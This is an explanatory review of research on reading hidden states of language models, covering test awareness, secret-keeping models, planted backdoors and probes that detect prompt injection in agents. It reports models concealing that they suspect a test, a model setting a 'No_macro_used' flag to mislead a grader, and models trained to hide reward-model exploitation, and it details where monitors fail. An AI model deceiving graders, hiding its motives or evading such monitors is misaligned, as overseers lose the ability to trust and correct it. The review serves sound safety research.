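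### Suspecting a test without saying so

Developers test models in invented situations to learn how they would behave in real ones. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and it may not mention that it recognised the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

In one test, Claude learned that an engineer called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude decided not to blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

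To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and generated a description for each token. Another model judged whether each description showed awareness of a test, and its judgements agreed with the researchers' on 97% of 186 descriptions. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its output. Claude also counted as aware in two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using it for coding, and both conversations were about designing evaluations.

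Counting a transcript on the strength of one description in 50 makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction *p* of descriptions, and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

An error rate of only 0.1% would therefore flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate on coding transcripts suggests that errors were rare there, but they may be more common on text that looks like an exam. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

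Nobody can observe that belief directly, so they checked whether the measure changed when the belief should:

- **Steering.** They built a vector from the difference between prompts that said Claude was being tested and matched prompts that didn't. Adding it raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered awareness.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

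These checks support the measure, but each has a limitation. Rewriting the prompt also makes the text itself look less like a test, so the decoder could have been judging the text. Adding the vector puts information about testing into the activations, much as in the experiment with "Hi." Subtracting it is more informative. Measured awareness fell even though the prompt stayed the same, so the unsteered readings must have depended partly on something the vector represents.

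The measure can also miss awareness that Claude puts in writing. On the blackmail test, Claude mentioned its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected it. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens next to Claude's remark didn't mention a test.

A researcher could instead ask Claude afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that Claude might work out the answer only when asked, and that a deceptive model might lie.

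NLAs have also revealed thoughts about grading. In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used a macro even though the task forbade macros, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's output never mentioned. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers found similar cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in which neither the prompt nor the output referred to grading.

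Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such thoughts affect behaviour. They told Claude Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and converted the edit into a change in Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. But the behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

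### Models trained to keep a secret

With a planted secret, researchers know the right answer in advance. Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation Oracles on three kinds of model that earlier researchers had trained to keep one:

- Twenty models give hints about a secret word, as in the game Taboo, but never say it.
- Other models answer as if the user were of a particular gender, and deny knowing it when asked.
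- One model follows extra instructions written in base64, a standard way of encoding text, and never reveals them.

For each task, the researchers took activations from prompts meant to make the model reveal its secret and asked the oracle one direct question. The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On the encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method.

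The Taboo result is the more impressive of the two because the secret word is not in the prompt, although the oracle was still wrong about four times out of five. The encoded instructions are in the prompt, and anyone who recognises base64 can decode them.

Methods that use only the model's text were also competitive. The best was to begin a user's message with words such as "The secret is" and let the model complete it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks and did worse on the third. The method works because the model is writing the user's text, and it learned to keep the secret when writing the assistant's. It therefore makes sense to try this method before training a decoder.

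### Does a decoder share the model's blind spot?

Karvonen and colleagues could train their oracles on the original model, but an auditor may have only the model that is hiding something. Training a decoder on that model seems natural, since the decoder would learn to read the activations it will be used on.

*When activation oracles learn not to read* found that this can backfire. Its authors trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles with the same questions and answers each time, changing only the model that supplied the activations. The table shows how often each kind of oracle recovered the word from models that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the game:

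| The oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The 94% isn't comparable with Karvonen and colleagues' 21%. The activations behind the 94% came from the models' responses, which often contained hints, and a person could guess "moon" from a good hint. The models in Karvonen and colleagues' Taboo test had also trained mostly on ordinary conversations, which may have left a fainter trace of the word. But the hints can't explain the drop from 94% to 35%, because all the oracles read activations from the same responses.

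Each oracle tended to miss the specific word hidden by the model it was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a model that hid "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a model that hid "moon" did the reverse. The oracles still represented the missing word internally, and removing their fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 made them more likely to give the right answer. With models that refused to talk about their word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

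There are two possible explanations. The oracle may conceal the word because it starts as a copy of a model that conceals it. Or it may learn to ignore the word during training. If every activation contains a trace of "leaf", but "leaf" is hardly ever the right answer to a training question, training rarely rewards the oracle for mentioning it.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the oracles inherited the habit or learned the blind spot from the activations. Its main text describes the oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the subject model, but its appendix describes an adapter on plain Qwen3-8B. If the oracles started from plain Qwen, they had no habit to inherit and must have learned the blind spot from the activations. Training one oracle on activations from many models might then prevent it. If they inherited the habit, starting from a model without it would be safer.

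Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no such blind spot in a comparable case. They built an NLA from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. That version had also learned to conceal this motive. Its information about the flaws came from invented documents describing a study at Oxford. The NLA's training data included none of these documents, but its descriptions still mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study.

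An AI agent with access to this NLA could work out why the model behaved as it did without seeing the model's training data. However, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea of exploiting a reward model.

So a decoder that starts from a concealing model can still reveal what the model conceals. The training objective may explain the difference. An Activation Oracle learns to give set answers, while an NLA is rewarded for anything that helps identify an activation. The motive also appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's reply, and a concept that is present only some of the time helps the reconstructor more than one that is always present. But the two studies differ in model, secret and scale, so this explanation is only a guess.

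A simple precaution is to train the decoder on an earlier version of the model and apply it to the current one, as Anthropic typically does with its NLAs. This helps only if the earlier version didn't already have the behaviour.

### Training the model to report on itself

Researchers can also train the model to describe its own behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven have a hidden behaviour. For example, one switches to French after a rare string of characters, and another adds a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. The eighth is a control with no hidden behaviour.

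The earlier method, Introspection Adapters, trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours. Researchers then attach it to a new model and ask that model about itself. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% for some behaviours to zero for others. Where the method failed, the model confidently described the wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), trains a new adapter for each model. It first runs the model on up to 500 examples from its fine-tuning data and on the same number of ordinary prompts. The difference between the average activations gives a direction *v* for the hidden behaviour. The adapter then learns to answer general questions about the model's habits while keeping its activations *h* close to that direction. The penalty at each layer is

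max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

The penalty is 0.15 when the cosine similarity is 0.05 and zero once the similarity reaches 0.2. Another penalty keeps the model describing the behaviour, such as answering in French, instead of performing it.

SAR detected all seven behaviours and produced about half as many made-up reports as Introspection Adapters. But SAR needs the fine-tuning data, and an auditor who has that data can read it and would be unlikely to miss poisoned fish recipes. Kutsyk and Zieliński respond that the reports predicted broad misbehaviour that wasn't obvious from the examples. To show how much SAR adds, researchers would have to show that it predicts the fine-tuned model's behaviour better than a strong language model that reads the same data.

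SAR also trains the model on answers that begin with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that". An answer that begins this way has to report something, so this training could encourage a model with no hidden behaviour to invent one.

SAR and an Activation Oracle are both adapters on a copy of the model that put information from activations into words. The oracle receives activations from a particular text, so it can answer questions about a single moment, such as whether the model is making up a record. SAR learns one direction from many examples, so it describes a lasting habit of the model. It could show an auditor that a model sometimes replies in French, but it isn't designed to detect whether the model used a hint in a given conversation.

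## Do simple probes keep working when the input misleads the model?

Researchers can check a probe's score directly against a known label, without judging whether a written answer is correct. Probes therefore give clearer evidence than decoders about whether activations stay informative when something misleads the model.

Simple probes are good at detecting that a model has read a planted instruction, although part of their success comes from cues unrelated to the instruction. The probes that detect the instruction best can be poor at predicting whether the model will obey it.

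Most of these studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. If two attacks score 0.99 and 0.95 and two harmless texts score 0.8 and 0.7, the AUROC is 1, but a monitor that flags everything above 0.5 will flag both harmless texts too.

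### Recovering an answer the model doesn't give

Early work asked whether activations still hold the right answer when a model gives a wrong one. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for it without using any labelled answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. A probe gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

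loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add to 1, since exactly one of the statements should be true. The second penalises uncertainty, because a probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy the first. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts pushed the models towards incorrect answers.

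But a probe can also minimize this loss by tracking a property other than truth. Suppose the prompt mentions Alice, who has an opinion on every question. She agrees with exactly one statement in each pair, so a probe that tracks her opinion can also reach a loss of zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes a general version of this objection and reports that such methods tend to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

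In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes on labeled prompts without Bob, then tested them on prompts with Bob, where the models' answers were unreliable. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the AUROC were 0.9 without Bob and 0.2 with him, recovering 89% of the gap would raise it to about 0.82. On questions harder than the training ones, the probe recovered 75% of the gap.

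These models still needed to represent the truth to answer prompts without Bob correctly. A model that has simply learned something false may not represent the right answer anywhere.

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) uses probes to read facts about the prompt rather than facts about the world. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the probes first identify names and occupations at individual tokens. A second step works out who has which job by comparing the tokens within a small part of the activation space, where words that belong together have similar vectors. This produces propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Under prompt injection, a planted backdoor and gender bias, the propositions stayed faithful to the prompt while the models' answers did not. However, the researchers chose the set of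 possible facts in advance, and an auditor may not know which facts a model will misstate.

Later results have made researchers more cautious about what probes detect. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) cite a deception probe that flagged conversations about deception even when the response was honest.

### Has the agent read a planted instruction?

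Most of the 2026 work is about agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for instance to read email or make payments. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a file containing a command to send money to the attacker's account.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to detect injected instructions in eight open models. They ran the models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. They labelled each point where the agent was about to act as positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. Each probe read the activation just before the agent began its reply.

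The researchers divided AgentDojo into 92 settings, each combining an application, a type of attack and a system prompt for the agent. They trained the probes on eight settings, and their strictest test used 16 others in which all three elements were new. With the best layer for each model, AUROC on this test ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. Model size made little difference. A model with 2 billion parameters reached 0.979, and Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion, reached 0.977. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked each layer by its score on the same test.

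The probes also transferred well. A probe trained on a single setting still scored 0.944 on GLM-5.2, and an English-trained probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.940 in Chinese. The researchers then had a language model rewrite injections until they fooled the agent. The existing probes for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B detected these with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. These attacks were optimised only to fool the agent, though, and an attacker who also optimised against the probe might evade it more often.

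In another test, Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on transcripts from the other models. The probe on Qwen3-8B detected injections about as well as the other models' own probes did. This is useful for monitoring closed models, but it means the probe's success doesn't depend on anything available only inside the agent.

### High scores from the wrong cues

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show how a probe can score almost perfectly without recognising malicious content. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing sessions through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads screenshots as well as text, and planted one injection in each session. One version displayed the injection as a banner over the page. They trained a linear probe on 48 sessions, set 12 aside and tested on the remaining 20.

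The probe separated pages with the malicious banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then changed the banner's contents but kept its position and shape, and scored the new pages with the same probe:

| Banner contents | This banner vs clean pages | Malicious banner vs this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
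| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

So the probe mostly detected a banner with writing on it. It ranked malicious banners above harmless instructions more often than not, so it may also have responded somewhat to meaning. But the test was small, and the 95% interval for the comparison with scrambled text runs from 0.33 to 0.65.

For injections placed in text, the probe scored 0.705 or 0.771, depending on where the text appeared. A classifier that used only four numbers about each step scored 1.000, but one of those numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. That difference is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attack. A monitor in real use wouldn't have this number, which makes the probe's lower score less damaging.

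Kale and Vishwanath looked for shortcuts in text-only agents by applying Dong and colleagues' method to six open models, with about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model. In the standard data, the negative examples are other moments from attacked runs, so moments with an injection also differ from them in how far into the conversation they occur and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the model, scored between 0.91 and 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

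Dong and colleagues considered this problem and reasoned that a probe relying on shortcuts would do much worse in new settings than in training. They found that this gap shrank as they added training data. But this test can't detect a shortcut that also works in the new settings, and AgentDojo tends to put injections at predictable moments in all of its applications.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. In applications seen in training, the probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87. The probes do detect part of the injection, since the AUROC of the seven-number baseline fell much further, to between 0.65 and 0.75. But at the default threshold of 0.5, the probes raised a great many false alarms.

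The remedy was to add clean twins to the training data, along with "look-alikes" that put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table gives the median percentage of cases flagged by the standard probe and by one trained on the improved data:

| What the agent has just read | Standard, seen applications | Improved, seen applications | Standard, new applications | Improved, new applications |
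|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attack without special formatting | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

Only the last row should have high numbers. The improved probe also uses a slightly different classifier, but that classifier still flagged 59% of twins and 95% of look-alikes when trained on the standard data. The new examples therefore account for most of the improvement.

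They also have a drawback, because in new applications the improved probe missed far more attacks written as plain text. Its advantage also depends on the threshold. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of a new application's normal tool results, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the improved probe caught 74%. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, so the shortcut does less harm.

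A simple word-count classifier that read only the latest tool result did at least as well as the improved probe at telling attacks from their twins, but it was worse at catching plain-text attacks. When each monitor's threshold was reused in new applications, the classifier caught 38% of successful attacks and the probe caught 82%. Activations may therefore make a monitor easier to move to a new product, even when they help little in detecting familiar attacks.

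### Detecting an attack and predicting whether it works

The labels in these studies record whether an injection was present, so even a perfect probe could fail to predict what the agent will do. Dong and colleagues examined 634 moments at which their probe correctly detected an injection in Qwen3-8B's input. In 47.0% of them, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it never discussed the risk in its reasoning.

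They then used the probe to trigger a defence. Whenever it fired, they began the model's reasoning with a short passage about injections. This cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the passage at every turn was almost as effective, at 3.6%, but it reduced the model's success on normal tasks from 65.6% to 54.3%. When they inserted it only after the probe fired, success on normal tasks was 69.1%.

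Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, scored five detection methods separately on attacks that worked and attacks that failed. Both researchers work at the security company Operant AI. They used 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and compared them with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The table gives AUROC:

| Method | What it measures | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
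|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | Words related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Probe from Dong and colleagues | Presence of an injection in a tool result | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | Whether planted text resembles a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving from the task to planted text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

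PIShield and the Jacobian lens did better on failed attacks than on successful ones, on both models. On Gemma, the Jacobian lens was close to chance on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise and reject a blatant injection, while a subtler one can influence the response without the model recognising it as an attack. If so, a readout of what the model has recognised could be weakest on successful attacks, which matter most.

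The other three methods did better on successful attacks, but the wording of the attacks may explain part of this. To get enough successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that ended in a sentence presenting the planted instruction as authoritative. The stronger versions make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks, so a method could do better by responding to the added sentence. They make up only 53 of Qwen's 800, and the pattern is the same, so the added sentence is probably not the whole explanation.

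Comparing each group with harmless prompts also leaves out the most useful comparison, between attacks that work and attacks that fail. *BASIS* (Qin and colleagues, 2026), cited by Gupta and Tembey, compared the two. A probe trained to detect injections scored 1.000 at that task across six models, but only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained on the outcomes averaged 0.953, so the activations contained much more information about the outcome than the first probe used.

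A probe may learn the right distinction but read it at a layer where changing it has no effect. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe can tell from a model's activations if text is an instruction or data. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction after "Execute this request" and data after "Summarize this note". They built 1,440 prompts in which quotation marks were linked to whether the text was an instruction or data, and reversed that link between training and testing so that a probe relying on quotation marks would fail. When only the content was new, AUROC was 0.962 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.955 for Llama-3.1-8B. With the link reversed, it was only slightly lower, at 0.924 and 0.918. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

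The researchers then paired a prompt asking for the weather with one asking for a calculation, and copied the part of the activation along the instruction–data direction from one to the other. Doing this in layers 8 to 16 of Qwen never changed the model's choice of tool, but doing it in layers 18 to 22 changed 82% to 98% of choices. The text's role as instruction or data was already readable before the layers where the edit took effect.

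This edit's effect on the choice of tool is surprising, because both prompts were genuine requests and differed in the tool they needed. The direction may also carry information about tools in the later layers. Yu and colleagues say the experiment measures sensitivity to that direction and doesn't isolate the effect of role.

### Can a probe trained on ordinary use catch errors under attack?

Nobody can collect examples of every attack in advance, so a probe trained on ordinary use would be more practical if it kept working under attack. It may not, since the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained to predict jailbreak success did much worse on jailbreak methods that were not in their training data.

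*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tests this for incorrect tool calls, such as calls to the wrong tool or with the wrong arguments. Bhandari and Lingthep trained probes on ordinary AgentDojo runs, then tested them on both ordinary runs and runs with three kinds of attack. They divided the tasks into five groups and tested each probe only on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

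They also measured the model's uncertainty from its output probabilities while it wrote the call. This measure, called entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The table gives AUROC:

| Model | Probe, ordinary use | Probe, prompt injection | Probe, tool poisoning | Probe, system override | Entropy, system override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
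| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.575 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.431 | 0.758 |

Prompt injection and tool poisoning hardly affected the probes. System override lowered all three scores, and on Qwen2.5-14B the probe ranked correct calls as riskier than incorrect ones more often than not. The probe did worse than entropy in all twelve combinations of model and condition, but after correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-14B under system override.

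These probes were weak even in ordinary use, possibly because of their design. Bhandari and Lingthep generally trained a separate probe for each step of a task. With 96 tasks and a fifth of them held out, each of these probes had at most 77 training examples. The probes also read only the last layer, although other studies often find the strongest signals in earlier layers. A better probe might have kept working when the input was misleading, so the result is more a warning about this kind of monitor than evidence that the activations lacked the information.

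Entropy also has an advantage, because it uses the tool call the model has already written, whereas the probe makes its prediction before the call begins. The comparison is still reasonable for blocking errors, because a system could compute entropy before executing the call.

### A signal that probes miss

A probe can also fail while the signal it seems meant to detect controls the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a backdoor during its first stage of training. After a three-word Latin phrase, the model switches from English to French. In a test on 100 prompts, the model favoured French in 98% of cases after the phrase, but in only 12% when the researchers shuffled the phrase's nine tokens.

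The researchers trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. But on English text followed by the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero in layers 17 to 26. The probability rose to about 1 only at the end of the network.

The signal was still present in the activation at the last token. When the researchers replaced that activation, at any layer, with one from a run whose trigger they had corrupted, the push towards French disappeared. Some of their replacements produced garbled text, which would make this test too easy, so they repeated it at three layers with ordinary English words in place of the trigger. Replacing the activation still removed about 95% of the effect.

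The paper proposes that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that normally separates French from English. The evidence for this geometry is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because in layers 16 to 29 the French-English direction varied too much between sentence pairs to give a stable axis to compare with the signal.

Another, simpler explanation is that the probes had learned to recognise French text, and the input was in English and Latin. Their output was reasonable for identifying the language of the input, but the aim was to predict which language the model would write next. A probe trained on triggered and shuffled prompts might detect the signal easily, but only someone who already knew the trigger could build that training set.

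### From probes to decoders

When a probe passes tests like the clean twins, the activation contains information that a decoder could report. A decoder that receives the same activation may still fail to report that information, as some Activation Oracles did with hidden words.

A decoder may also describe the same information in different terms. Dong and colleagues tested 128 candidate descriptions of what their injection probes detect. They gave each model a description and its opposite as options A and B, and checked whether the model's preference between them rose and fell with the probe's score. "Prompt-injection risk is present" didn't rank first for any of the eight models. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." If a decoder gave that description, a judge looking for the word "injection" might mark it wrong.

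The same experiment shows that self-report can work when the question is specific. On seven of the eight models, the model's choice between A and B was enough to detect injections with an AUROC between 0.837 and 0.947 when the question used the most predictive description about injections. Picking the best of 96 such descriptions makes these numbers somewhat too high. Even so, a decoder that beats a vague question such as "What were you thinking about?" may not beat a well-chosen multiple-choice question.

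A probe's failure is even weaker evidence about decoders, because it applies only to one question, one set of training examples and the layers that the researchers tried. The language probes didn't detect that Gaperon was about to switch to French, whereas a Natural Language Autoencoder predicted Claude's switches to Russian, though Claude is a different model and had no planted trigger. A decoder trained only on ordinary text could miss the Latin trigger too. Researchers could test this by giving a decoder activations from layers 17 to 26 of Gaperon, taken from triggered and shuffled prompts, and asking which language the model will write next.

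## How do we know a decoder is reading the model rather than the text or guessing?

A decoder can answer correctly without detecting anything about the subject model beyond what the prompt reveals. Suppose a user writes "My father takes warfarin. Can he have ibuprofen for his back?" and a researcher asks the decoder whether the model has noticed a danger. The activations contain information about the user's words, so the decoder may recover "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" from them. The decoder is itself a language model and has learned from its own training that the two drugs together can cause bleeding. It can therefore answer yes even if the subject model hasn't noticed the danger.

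A decoder that reads the text rather than the model is doing text inversion, which is hard to spot because its answers are often right. A decoder could also say yes because the question mentions a danger. Researchers have found signs of both problems, as well as confidently stated fabrications, in several kinds of decoder. The best evidence that decoders sometimes read the model itself comes from tests that change the activations while keeping the text the same.

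### How much of the text a decoder can recover

Li and colleagues found that a language model given only the text answered simple factual questions as well as a trained decoder did. The decoder could have achieved its score by recovering the text from the activations (text inversion), but only if the activations contain enough of the text to answer the questions. To check this, the researchers trained a separate Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama then answered the factual questions from the reconstructed text alone.

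When the reconstruction used activations from every token, Llama averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of question, the same as the decoder. Reconstructions from a single activation were much less accurate. These questions therefore can't rule out that decoders work by reconstructing the text, though the result doesn't show that they do.

To test whether decoders convey privileged information, which nobody could get by prompting the model from outside, Li and colleagues trained subject models on biographies of fictional people. The decoder, trained on Pan and colleagues' data, had never seen the biographies. It therefore had to get each person's country, favourite food and so on from the activations. The table gives accuracy for the person's country:

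| What the subject model had learned | Decoder with activations | Llama with only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes typical of each person's name | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Invented names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decoder did well only when a name was enough for a good guess. Li and colleagues suggest that it beat Llama in the first row because it had learned in training to answer briefly, and an answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens. With shuffled attributes, the decoder gave the stereotypical answers more often than the ones the subject model had learned.

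The decoder may have scored these zeros because the facts were hard for any method to find in the activations, rather than because it ignored them. In a later experiment with 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the subject model's activations, and it scored only between 0.18 and 0.38.

In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the decoder's underlying model on the invented people but did not train the subject model on them. A faithful decoder should then have nothing to report, yet it gave the "correct" attribute 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. With so few possible answers, some of these were probably lucky guesses, but those weren't read from the subject model either.

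The same problem could affect work on misled models. If a model's prompt states that Rome is the capital of France, a decoder might report that the model still represents Paris as the capital only because the decoder learned the right answer in training. Li and colleagues suggest testing decoders on inputs where the decoder and the subject model would give different answers. If the decoder changes its answer when it receives the subject model's activations, it's probably using them.

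### Vague answers and confident inventions

In March 2026, researchers tested the original Activation Oracles on a range of safety-relevant tasks, mostly with Qwen3-32B as the subject model. The oracles' answers were often vague. The researchers asked them 77 questions about the model's reasoning on maths, physics and logic problems, and Claude Opus judged about half of the answers vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is working through a calculation" is hard to prove wrong and gives an auditor almost no information.

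Other answers were specific but made up. While the model worked on arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described arranging the letters of "BANANA". When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the model wrote them, the oracle kept returning 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

The researchers then designed a test that text inversion couldn't pass. They gave the model maths problems with and without a necessary measurement. From the model's reasoning they picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in either version. Because the tokens were identical, a decoder could use only the activations to tell which version the model had read. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and never correctly named the missing information.

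Another possible reason for this failure is that the model never detected that anything was missing, so its activations contained no sign of it. A probe trained to separate the two versions would help show whether the decoder is poor or the activations lack the information.

The same tests also produced a more encouraging result. The researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" vector to the model's activations, too little for a language model reading the output to detect a difference. The oracle still detected the shift. It can't have done this through text inversion, but the result covers only one concept, which the researchers had added themselves.

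### Better training and better measurement

*Building Better Activation Oracles*, a June 2026 reply co-written by Karvonen, accepts that the original oracles were vague and often made things up, but argues that some of their poor scores came from how researchers had measured them.

One example is sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. On a task that asked whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as a coin toss, but an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC reported for probes, and a small example shows how the two numbers can differ. Suppose the oracle's score is positive when it prefers "Yes" to "No", and that it produces these scores:

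| Response | Scores |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | −1, −2, −2.5 |
| Not sycophantic | −2.2, −3, −4 |

Every score is negative, so the oracle answers "No" all six times and is right three times, for an accuracy of 0.50. AUC compares each sycophantic response with each non-sycophantic one, which makes nine pairs. The sycophantic response has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The oracle can partly tell the two kinds of response apart, but it is strongly biased toward answering "No".

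That correction is useful, but anyone using the oracle must still choose a cut-off, which requires labelled examples. It also can't explain the whole disagreement, because the AUC was already 0.60 on the sycophancy task in the March tests. That estimate was rough because the task had only 20 prompts, and the two studies' tasks may have differed in difficulty. A high AUC also doesn't rule out that the oracle is reconstructing the reasoning it was asked about.

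The original oracle also did better with more activations. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of thought, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Hallucinations also became less common with more activations. But a longer window lets the oracle reconstruct more of the text, so the improvement doesn't show that it relies less on the text.

Another remedy is consensus sampling, in which researchers ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep its answer only if at least 80% of the samples agree. On the Taboo game, accuracy without the filter was 46.6%. The filter kept 19.4% of items, and 94.3% of the answers it kept were correct. For every 1,000 items, it would keep about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard roughly 280 correct answers.

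Consensus removes only errors that vary between samples, so an oracle that always predicts 12 would pass easily. So would the oracles that were confidently wrong about a word hidden by the model they were trained on. The published figures come from one task with a short, definite answer. For open questions, someone would first have to decide when two differently worded answers agree.

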